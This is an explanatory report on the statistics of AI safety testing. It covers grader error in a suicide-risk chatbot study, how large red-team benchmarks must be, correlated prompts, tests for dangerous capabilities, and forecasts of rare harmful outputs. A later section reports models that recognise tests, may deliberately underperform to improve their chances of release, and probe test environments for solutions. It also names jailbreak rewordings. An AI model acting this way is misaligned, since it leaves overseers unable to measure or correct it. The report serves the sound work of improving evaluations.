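In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots treat people at risk of suicide. Spring Health, the mental-health company that employs most of the researchers, developed the test with outside advice. AI models play the users, following ten profiles that differ in how much danger the person is in and how openly they talk about it. The researchers generated 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians from a team of six rated each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot noticed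 the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. The options for each point were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant".

The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An AI judge using the same instructions agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. These scores average over all the ratings, including the many easy ones, but a safety test depends on sensitivity, the share of harmful cases the judge catches. Of the 106 ratings that the clinicians' consensus put at "high potential for harm", the four AI judges caught between 77.4% and 84.9%, so even the best judge missed about one in seven.

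The study also reports that the main judge underestimated the risk in 4.5% of its 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians and overestimated it in 3.9%. Most of those comparisons involved no serious harm. In the 322 cases where a clinician gave the worst rating, the judge gave a milder one 61 times, or 19%. The 53 overestimates are about 6% of the 868 cases that a clinician rated as best practice or suboptimal, so the judge's specificity on those cases was about 94%.

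Evaluators who know a grader's sensitivity and specificity can correct for its errors. Let p be the true harm rate. The grader flags a share of the harmful cases equal to its sensitivity, and it wrongly flags a share of the harmless cases equal to 1 minus its specificity. The total flagged is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives:

flagged rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p + (1 − specificity)

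and solving for p gives:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers with a true harm rate of 1%, and the grader has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. The grader flags 80 of the 100 harmful answers and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. That is 278 answers, or 2.78%, almost three times the true rate. The formula recovers the true rate, since (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78 = 0.01, or 1%.

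When harm is rare, the correction depends heavily on the grader's specificity. If the evaluators assumed a specificity of 99%, the same 278 flags would give a harm rate of 2.3%. If they assumed 97%, the result would be an impossible −0.3%. To measure a specificity of 98% to within 0.2 points, clinicians would have to check about 18,800 harmless answers by hand. The adjusted pass mark in *Noisy but Valid* also depends on the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

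Having clinicians read every flagged answer is usually cheaper. In the example, they would read 278 answers, dismiss 198 and confirm 80. If they make no mistakes, this removes all the false alarms, and the formula reduces to the confirmed rate divided by the sensitivity, which gives 0.8% / 0.8 = 1%. The clinicians still don't see the 20 harms that were never flagged, so the evaluators have to allow for them with a larger sample.

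For the hospital's dosage system, the pharmacists' limit was 1 serious error in 1,000, which required 2,995 clean cases. If a grader catches 80% of serious errors, it would detect only 0.8 errors per 1,000 answers from a system at the limit, so the sample must grow to 2,995 / 0.8, or about 3,744 cases. If the grader catches only half, the sample must be 5,990. At 98% specificity, the pharmacists would also expect to dismiss about 75 false alarms among the 3,744 answers before they could call the result clean.

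A grader's sensitivity may not carry over from one setting to another. VERA-MH's main judge agreed with clinicians most when the simulated user was in imminent danger and said so openly. Real people often only hint at danger, and the simulations did not reproduce this reliably. Clinicians' ratings of how openly the simulated users spoke matched the intended level only 37% of the time, and the clinicians found the users' way of talking only somewhat realistic. A grader may therefore miss more harms in real conversations than in the test. The chatbot may also behave differently when tested, as the next section discusses. Anthropic asks grant applicants to compare their graders with human experts, report the agreement and read a sample of transcripts themselves. For a safety threshold, applicants should also report their graders' sensitivity to the most severe harms.

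### More raters or more cases

In the VERA-MH study, all three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 instances. When two of them disagreed, the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The rule for combining ratings can therefore affect the harm rate as much as the chatbot does.

Three of the studies above combined their raters' verdicts differently. Wu and colleagues treated an action as potentially severe only if all three physicians did. Bentley and colleagues used the majority verdict. Areias and colleagues counted a message as risky if even one psychologist flagged it, because missing a person in danger is worse than a false alarm. The table shows how these rules would affect the results for a chatbot with a true harm rate of 1%, if each of three raters independently caught 80% of harms and wrongly flagged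 5% of harmless answers.

| Answer counts as harmful if | Real harms counted | Harmless answers counted as harmful | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three raters flag it | 51% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| At least two flag it | 90% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Any one flags it | 99% | 14% | 15% |

The measured rate varies thirtyfold for the same chatbot, depending on how many raters have to agree. The actual spread would be narrower, because the same ambiguous answers confuse everyone and raters' mistakes are therefore not really independent. Still, a harm threshold means little unless the people who set it also specify how many raters must agree.

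On a fixed budget, paying for more raters per case means testing fewer cases. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology studied this trade-off in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). They took datasets in which many people had rated each item, added simulated data with similar patterns of disagreement, and looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. On every dataset, at least one performance measure could reliably compare two models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the split that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. Having many raters helped most with measures that account for the full spread of opinion.

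That is much more than the two to five raters in the clinical studies, but the advice is meant for comparing models on questions where people reasonably disagree, such as whether a reply was supportive. For ruling out a rare harm, the number of conversations matters more than the number of raters per conversation. A thousand ratings can bound the harm rate at 3% at best if they cover 100 conversations with ten raters each, or at 0.3% if they cover 1,000 conversations with one rater each. The 0.3% bound holds only if a single rater reliably recognises the harm.

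A team can combine the two by having one grader read every answer and sending the flagged ones to a panel. To find out what the grader missed, the panel also has to read a random sample of the answers the grader cleared. In the example with 10,000 answers, the grader cleared 9,722, of which 20 are harmful, or about 1 in 486. The panel would have to read nearly 1,500 cleared answers to expect to find three harmful ones.

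## Red-team benchmarks: what a test with no failures shows

Clinicians who grade medical chatbots usually find some harmful answers, but a developer that tests whether a model will help someone build a bomb may find none, and must then decide how much that proves. Developers often run such tests with a *red-team benchmark*, a fixed list of requests written to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, contains 520 requests. A test case here is one request and the model's response, except where an attacker adapts each request to the previous reply.

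In July 2026 Kaur audited eight widely used safety suites to find which harm rates each is large enough to rule out. Kaur assumed these rates using published estimates of how often models fail, not anyone's judgement of how much harm is tolerable, and calls them defensible rather than authoritative. The audit therefore shows what a suite of a given size could establish if someone chose a given rate as the limit.

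### How far a clean result shifts the odds

The clean-result formula gives the chance that an unsafe system gets through a test without a failure. Kaur compares it with the chance that a safe system does, because a result is evidence of safety only if safe systems produce it more often. If an unsafe system has harm rate p_u and a safe one has p_s, then for n independent prompts:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

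A ratio of 1 means the clean result is equally probable from either system, so it is no evidence. A ratio of 0.1 means it is ten times as probable from the safe system. The odds that the system is unsafe after the test are the odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. Kaur usually sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate, because 50% is the reduction most often claimed in safety reports.

A system that fails on 1 request in 100 has a 0.5% chance of getting through AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure, and one that fails on 1 in 200 has a 7.4% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.073, so someone who thought the two failure rates equally likely before seeing a test with no failures should afterwards put the probability of the unsafe rate, 1 in 100, at about 7%. The table repeats the calculation for rarer harms.

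| Unsafe rate | Clean result if unsafe | Clean result at half that rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the unsafe rate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 200 | 7.4% | 27% | 0.27 | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 97% | 0.97 | 49% |

AdvBench is therefore quite informative about a harm at 1 in 100 and nearly useless for one at 1 in 10,000.

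A single failure can favour either the higher or the lower rate, depending on which rates are being compared. If the choice is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, one harmful answer in 520 favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.5, which is stronger evidence than a clean result would have been for the lower rate. If the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, evaluators should expect about five failures from the unsafe system and between two and three from the safer one, so seeing only one favours the safer system by almost seven to one. According to Kaur, a clean result on a 520-prompt test is stronger evidence than one failure when the higher of the two rates is above about 1 in 750, and weaker when it is below that.

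These comparisons are about how often a model does something. If evaluators can reproduce a harmful answer, they also know the model is capable of giving it, but no number of clean results can rule out that capability.

### Where a bigger benchmark stops helping

Evaluators can solve the likelihood ratio for the number of prompts. If they need the ratio to be no higher than some value τ, then:

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

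For a harm at 1 in 100, halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts and cutting them tenfold takes 458. Each figure grows about tenfold when the harm is ten times rarer. Kaur turns this into a boundary by assuming a largest feasible test, N prompts:

lowest rate a test can address ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − p_s/p_u))

A test with no failures can provide the required evidence only if the harm's rate is above the boundary. For rarer harms, the ratio stays too close to 1 even when evaluators run as many prompts as their budget allows. If they can run at most 100,000 prompts and need only to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. For harms rarer than the boundary, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. One candidate is extrapolation from observed behaviour to rates nobody has observed, which the next section covers. Kaur does not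 say that any particular weapons risk falls below the boundary, since nobody has measured those rates well.

When a harm is too rare for a test to measure, evaluators can also count something more common. A grader that flags partial instructions for making a toxin will flag more answers than one that flags only complete instructions, so a test of the same size can give some information about the rate. But that rate is for partial instructions, and someone who knows the chemistry has to judge how often those would lead to the harm that matters.

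### What the audit found

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, enough to keep the false-pass rate below 5% for a harm rate of 1 in 100. At the sizes Kaur audited, none has the 2,995 needed for a rate of 1 in 1,000. A system with that lower rate would get a clean result 73% of the time on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, 59% on AdvBench and 12% on the largest set in the audit, a filtered Chinese-language subset of SafetyBench with 2,100 questions. After a clean run on AdvBench, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 1 in 174. Kaur argues that developers should publish that bound instead of reporting that they saw no harmful outputs.

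The suites are worse at comparing models. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, needs 3,679 prompts per model to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power. AdvBench has 23% power to detect that fall, HarmBench 19% and the SafetyBench subset 59%. Half of the suites have enough prompts to detect a fall from 8% to 4% in a common harm.

These percentages depend only on the number of prompts in each suite, so they do not rank the suites by quality. A list with 520 copies of one request would have the same calculated power as AdvBench. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, contains harmless requests and measures how often a model wrongly refuses them. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so a model can score well on it and still write malware when asked. Kaur includes both because developers use all eight suites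 to support the same kind of claim about release.

Researchers also often use only part of a suite. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) cites published evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. By the clean-result formula, 40 prompts without a failure leave an upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate. Beyer and colleagues accept that academics have limited computing power and that a noisy result can still show that an idea works. But they object that each team picks a different subset, so the next team has to rerun everything to make a fair comparison. They also found requests in AdvBench about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, so whether an answer counts as a failure depends on whose law the grader applies.

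### Is the boundary a calculation or a judgement?

In Kaur's view the boundary is "a computable quantity rather than a matter of expert judgment." The required ratio τ does come from a formula. Let L be the harm of releasing an unsafe system divided by the harm of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing is the better choice if its expected harm is no greater than the expected harm of waiting:

P(unsafe after the test) × L ≤ P(safe after the test) × 1

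Dividing both sides by L and by the probability that the system is safe shows that the odds of the system being unsafe must be no more than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds, O, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the test. So the ratio has to be no more than:

τ = 1 / (L × O)

The arithmetic is correct, but it needs at least four inputs. The first row of the table uses those of the regulator in the first section, who considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay, gives even odds before testing that the system is safe, is concerned about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and considers half that rate safe. Each later row changes one input.

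| Assumption | Ratio required | Clean prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.01 | 9,204 |
| Unsafe release is 10 times worse than delay | 0.1 | 4,602 |
| Unsafe release is 1,000 times worse than delay | 0.001 | 13,806 |
| 10% chance beforehand that the system is unsafe | 0.09 | 4,813 |
| 1% chance beforehand that the system is unsafe | 0.99 | 21 |
| Harm rate of concern is 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 92,097 |
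| "Safe" means one-tenth of the unsafe rate | 0.01 | 5,115 |

The required sample grows only with the logarithm of the cost ratio, so a regulator who raises the ratio from 10 to 1,000 needs three times as many prompts. The prior odds can matter far more. A regulator who is 99% sure that the system is safe needs only 21 clean prompts, and one who is slightly surer needs none. A developer benefits from a low prior and usually has the most information about it. Anyone who sets a threshold this way should therefore explain their prior as carefully as their cost ratio.

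Expert panels have to supply the forecasts and tolerances behind the harm rate of concern and the losses from releasing or delaying a model, because statistics can't determine them. To say that releasing a model that helps with nerve agents is 100 times worse than a six-month delay, someone has to estimate what an attack would do and what patients or businesses would lose by waiting. The ceiling of 100,000 prompts is also an assumption. A developer that can generate and grade ten million prompts automatically has a boundary a hundred times lower, provided the prompts are independent.

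So experts, regulators or the developer must choose the formula's inputs before anyone can calculate the boundary. Some of Kaur's conclusions hold for most reasonable choices. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, even a regulator with a cost ratio of 1,000 and prior odds of 1 to 1 needs only 1,372 clean prompts, which is practical. At 1 in 100,000, the original regulator needs about 921,000. Between those rates, the conclusion depends on the inputs, and most of the thresholds discussed so far are in that range, including the pharmacists' 1 in 1,000.

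### Prompts that resemble one another

Benchmark writers often start with a few templates and reword them, so their prompts are related in the same way as the medical cases in NOHARM. The correction used there comes from the variance of the results. Suppose a family has m prompts, each with variance v, and the correlation between any two results is r. The variance of the family's total is m × v from the separate prompts plus m(m − 1) × r × v from the pairs. That is larger than it would be for independent prompts by a factor of:

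design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect. Kaur's illustrative values are families of 10 or 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, which give design effects of 1.9 and 3.4. If AdvBench were built that way, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to 274 or 153 independent ones, both below the 299 needed to test for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 100.

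This shortcut is only approximate when a test has no failures, because the design effect describes variance rather than the chance of seeing zero failures. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each family has its own harm rate that varies around the average. The table gives the chance that a system with an average harm rate of 1 in 100 has no failures on 520 prompts.

| Structure of the 520 prompts | Shortcut | Beta-binomial model |
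|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Families of 10, correlation 0.1 | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| Families of 25, correlation 0.1 | 21% | 7.6% |

Both methods give a probability of a false pass several times higher than the one calculated from the raw number of prompts. With the smaller families, though, the suite meets the 5% standard under one method but not the other.

Miller had brought a related correction to language-model testing in 2024. *Clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed, estimate the correlation from the results instead of assuming it. The evaluators take each pair of questions in the same family, multiply how far each score is from the overall average, and add these products to the usual variance:

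clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × sum over related pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum counts each pair in both orders. If related questions tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the usual one. Since error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, DROP's questions gave about the same precision as one-ninth as many independent questions. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the clustered error was 1.88 times the usual one.

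The method doesn't work when a model has no failures. Every score then equals the average, so every product is zero and the formula gives an error of zero. Evaluators have to take the correlation from other results instead, such as those of an earlier model that failed on some prompts.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why the unit of counting matters. The company tested 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Treating the prompts as independent, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the four cases are prompts, not responses. Users receive responses, so a claim about release needs the rate per response. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the number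 of harmful responses could be anything from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts got a bad response about half the time, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are strongly correlated.

Even so, that report was unusually informative. In a preliminary review of nine documents published by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that included exact counts of both failures and cases for a yes-or-no harm. No result included the information needed to correct for related prompts.

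### Concluding that a capability is absent

Developers and regulators often want to say that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as break into a server unaided. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns this into a testable claim that the model's success rate is below a safety threshold. The method is to assume that the rate is at or above the threshold, then check whether the number of successes in n independent attempts is low enough to reject that assumption. Each attempt at a task is one test case. The calculation is the same as the hospital's, with "success at a dangerous task" in place of "serious error", and the threshold again has to be chosen separately.

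Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied the method to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often do well on the companies' tests of biological and hacking skills, and that the companies usually don't explain why such results indicate that the models are safe.

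The ICML paper also uses a *sequential* test, in which evaluators check the evidence as it comes in and stop once it is strong enough. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the procedure, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s, needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is actually absent.

Suppose the hospital wants to tell a dosage system at the limit of 1 serious error in 1,000 from one at 1 in 5,000. After each answer, the evaluators divide the probability of the results so far from the safer system by their probability from the system at the limit. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the logarithm of this ratio after n answers with S errors, where p₀ is the limit and p₁ the safer rate:

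S × ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

Each good answer raises the ratio by 0.08%, and each serious error divides it by five. The hospital could pass the system when the ratio reaches 20 and reject it when the ratio falls below one-fifth. A system at the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and being wrongly passed, even though the evaluators check the ratio after every answer.

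A system that makes no errors passes after 3,743 answers, 41% fewer than the roughly 6,300 in the fixed plan that allows two errors. A system that makes one error passes after about 5,750 answers, and one that makes two errors in the first 2,000 fails. A system with an error rate of 1 in 5,000 passes about 90% of the time and needs about 5,200 answers on average. The hospital's original plan, which requires 2,995 answers with no errors, is shorter but rejects almost half of the systems with that error rate.

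As with testing in stages, a team that makes up its stopping rule as it goes, for example by checking an ordinary confidence interval every day and stopping when the result looks good, will pass too many bad systems. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses *confidence sequences*, ranges that remain valid however often the team checks them. The method also uses earlier models' results to choose the questions that will narrow the range fastest.

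Developers usually test for several dangerous capabilities at once, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adjust for this with standard corrections. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections can hide real risks. The two positions are compatible because the tests start from opposite assumptions. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi assume a model is dangerous until the data show otherwise, so a stricter standard makes it harder to call the model safe. Studies of whether AI helps people do harm usually assume no effect, so a stricter standard makes them less likely to detect one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends publishing both the corrected and the uncorrected figures.

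Researchers can also report what their null results could have missed. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which tests ways to help AI agents recover when a software tool fails without an error message, lists the smallest difference that each control comparison had an 80% chance of detecting. With 114 pairs of results, that difference was 17 to 19 percentage points.

### Requests that the benchmark leaves out

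All of these calculations apply only to the harm rate on requests like those in the test. Suppose 2% of real requests are in a language that the benchmark omits, and the model gives a harmful answer to 5% of those requests. Its overall harm rate is at least 1 in 1,000, yet it could answer a million English prompts without a failure. Adding more English prompts would only make the estimate of the harm rate on English requests more precise.

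Kaur compared the wording and meaning of prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with those of 9,089 real chatbot queries. Benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some of this difference is appropriate, because most people never ask a chatbot for anything dangerous and a red-team benchmark is supposed to imitate those who do. A comparison with real attacks would show how well the benchmarks imitate them, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

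Other evidence suggests that the benchmarks are narrow. Beyer and colleagues describe the prompts in common suites as repetitive, short, limited to a single exchange and almost always in English. Kaur cites attacks that got past models' refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. A model that has learned to refuse particular phrasings will do well on a benchmark that uses them. To check for this, evaluators can measure and report how often rewording a request changes the model's behaviour, and how well the model resists kinds of attack its developers had not seen.

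### Checking that the test can find the problem

A safety test needs a *positive control*, which is a model known to have the dangerous ability or tendency. Laboratories that test water for lead use the same method when they run a sample known to contain lead. If the instrument doesn't detect the lead in that sample, the laboratory learns nothing from the samples that tested clean.

Kaur applies this to red teams, whose members adapt their attacks to the model's replies. A test case is then one whole campaign, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. An expert who sends 100 messages in one campaign has run one trial, not 100. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign draws a harmful result from an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio after n separate campaigns without a harmful result is:

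[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.11. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm at 1 in 1,000. Three failed campaigns bring the ratio down to about 0.001. But if the attackers also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns give a ratio of only 0.13. If they succeed equally often against both kinds of model, a failed campaign provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. An attack method with a high success rate is therefore useful for this purpose only if it succeeds much less often against acceptable models.

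Evaluators measure q₁ with the positive control, which needs its own sample. If a red team finds the problem in a reference model in 18 of 20 campaigns, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from 68% to 99%. At the lower end, with q₀ still 10%, one campaign that finds nothing shifts the odds by a factor of 2.8 instead of 9. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that the evaluators already know to be acceptable. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build reference models but almost none publish how often their procedures detect the problem in them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists appropriate controls as a requirement for a valid assessment.

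A reference model can be too easy to catch. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues point out that researchers have found abilities that earlier tests missed, sometimes long after a model's release. They compare methods for uncovering such abilities on models trained to hide one. Such a model is a more demanding control than one that shows its abilities openly, but a real model might hide an ability in some other way.

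Inability is therefore harder to demonstrate than ability. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains, a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, so tests establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts arguments from inability for sufficiently weak systems if the developer also shows that the test was good enough to detect the ability. It is less confident in such arguments as a system's results approach the danger threshold.

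### Gaps in a set of tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests are sensitive to some levels of danger and not others. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and give the tests a detection rate at each level. Evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate of how dangerous the system is. The chance that they never notice a system has crossed a threshold is:

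P(miss) = exp( −(detection rate added up over all levels above the threshold) )

With the threshold at 5 and a detection rate of 0.5 at every level, the total above the threshold is 2.5 and the chance of a miss is 8%. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has built tests for the most dangerous abilities, the total falls to 0.9 and the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. If the threshold itself is in the poorly tested range, the chance is over 80%.

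Additional tests below the threshold don't change any of these figures, but they do help evaluators see how close a system is getting to that threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. The numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms and puts every kind of danger on a single scale. Still, it shows that a developer could double its test suite without becoming more likely to notice a dangerous system.

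### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. Anthropic found this in some scenarios with its own models, according to *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, September 2026), a news report on the company's 2026 Risk Report. The company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. It also warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a person told it to or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of release.

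Kumari also describes an OpenAI test of hacking skills in which models probed the test environment for the solutions. Getting answers this way makes a high score misleading, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model would hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI did not conclude that the models knew they were in a test.

The effect on sample size depends on how recognition works. Suppose an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising each prompt as a test, independently of the others, and behaves well on the ones it recognises. The test then has 50% sensitivity, as it would with a grader that misses half of all harms, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 5,990 clean cases instead of 2,995. At 90% recognition it takes about 30,000. Evaluators could in principle run that many cases, but they would have to know the recognition rate.

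Suppose instead that the model either recognises the whole test or doesn't. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout, it has at least a 10% chance of a clean result, however many prompts the evaluators use. The likelihood ratio therefore can't fall below 0.1. The regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay, and starts from even odds, needs a ratio of 0.01, so a clean result would not be enough on a benchmark of any size. Kaur argues more generally that if all of a model's answers follow from one decision about how to behave under test, extra answers add little information.

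A positive control doesn't fully solve this problem, because the reference model may not recognise the test while the model being tested does. Anthropic is trying to make recognition harder by building scenarios from transcripts of real work inside the company, on realistic infrastructure. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) doubt that better scenarios will always be enough. Rules in several places now call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, and the paper argues that tests of a model's outputs cannot provide it.

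Anthropic, too, plans to keep some of its safety arguments independent of realistic tests. It monitors models after release, which lets it observe harmful acts in real use instead of predicting them from a benchmark. But by then the harm may already have happened, and the company says its models may understand its monitoring better than researchers believe.

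## Rare harmful outputs: estimating rates too low to observe

Developers also try to estimate the rates of very rare harms before they release a model, which is difficult because widely used models receive so many requests. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If 1 message in 1,000 is a request that could lead to a particular harm, there are 2.5 million such requests a day. Testing 2,995 of these requests without seeing a harmful answer shows only that the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000, so there could still be 2,500 harmful answers a day. Showing that there is less than one a day would take about 7.5 million tests without a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak that fails thousands of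 times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use.

Researchers have two main ways to estimate such rates from fewer tests. They can extrapolate from the most dangerous prompts in a test to the more dangerous ones expected among many more uses. Or they can alter the model so that it often gives harmful answers, then correct the estimate for the alteration. In both methods, evaluators score each test prompt by its probability of getting a harmful answer instead of by a single answer.

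### A prompt's probability of harm

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in five open models, using the 313 requests in StrongREJECT without any jailbreak. With the randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, which did best, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An ordinary benchmark usually takes one answer per prompt, so it would have recorded most of these requests as passes.

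### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to forecast how a model will behave over many more prompts than they test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. The method has four steps.

First, they estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the harmful output. If the output is a fixed sentence, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each word. Otherwise they sample many answers and count. Second, they convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts, and keep the ten highest. Third, they fit a straight line relating the score to the share of prompts that score higher:

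ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Fourth, they extend the line. The most dangerous of n prompts should be about as dangerous as a one-in-n prompt, so they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back to a probability:

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

(The paper prints the first of these with a minus sign before b, which doesn't follow from its previous line.)

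The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is straight at high scores. They support this assumption with an analogy to how models improve during training, but the main support is that the line fits their data.

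Suppose evaluators test 1,000 prompts. The tenth most dangerous has a 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing the harmful output, and the most dangerous has a 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) chance. A line through those two points has a = −8.0 and b = −27.9. The exponent shrinks by a quarter between the two prompts, from −8 to −6. Under this model, it shrinks by a quarter of its remaining size with every tenfold increase in prompts.

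| Number of prompts | Probability for the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |

The forecast depends heavily on which prompts are in the test. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 prompts had been three times as dangerous, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1 in 430, and if it had been a third as dangerous, 1 in 18,000. Fitting the line to ten prompts instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

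The probability for the worst prompt is also different from a harm rate. The harm rate is the average of p over all the prompts in use, and the chance of at least one harmful answer in n uses is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If 500,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 99% chance of at least one harmful answer, even though no single prompt looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance, by sampling per-prompt probabilities from the tested prompts and the extrapolated tail.

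### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They then used small sets of these prompts to forecast the results on larger sets. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

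That is a favourable setting. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The table shows average errors, converted from the logarithms in the paper. The baseline method fits a bell curve to the scores of all prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
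| Probability for the worst prompt | about 50-fold | about 250-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set danger level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | about 20-fold | about 300-fold |

If the average error was 50-fold and 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Some of those misses may be harmless, since confusing a probability of 1 in a trillion with 1 in a quadrillion would not affect any decision. The tail method was less prone to false reassurance than the baseline, underestimating the probability 34% of the time compared with 72%.

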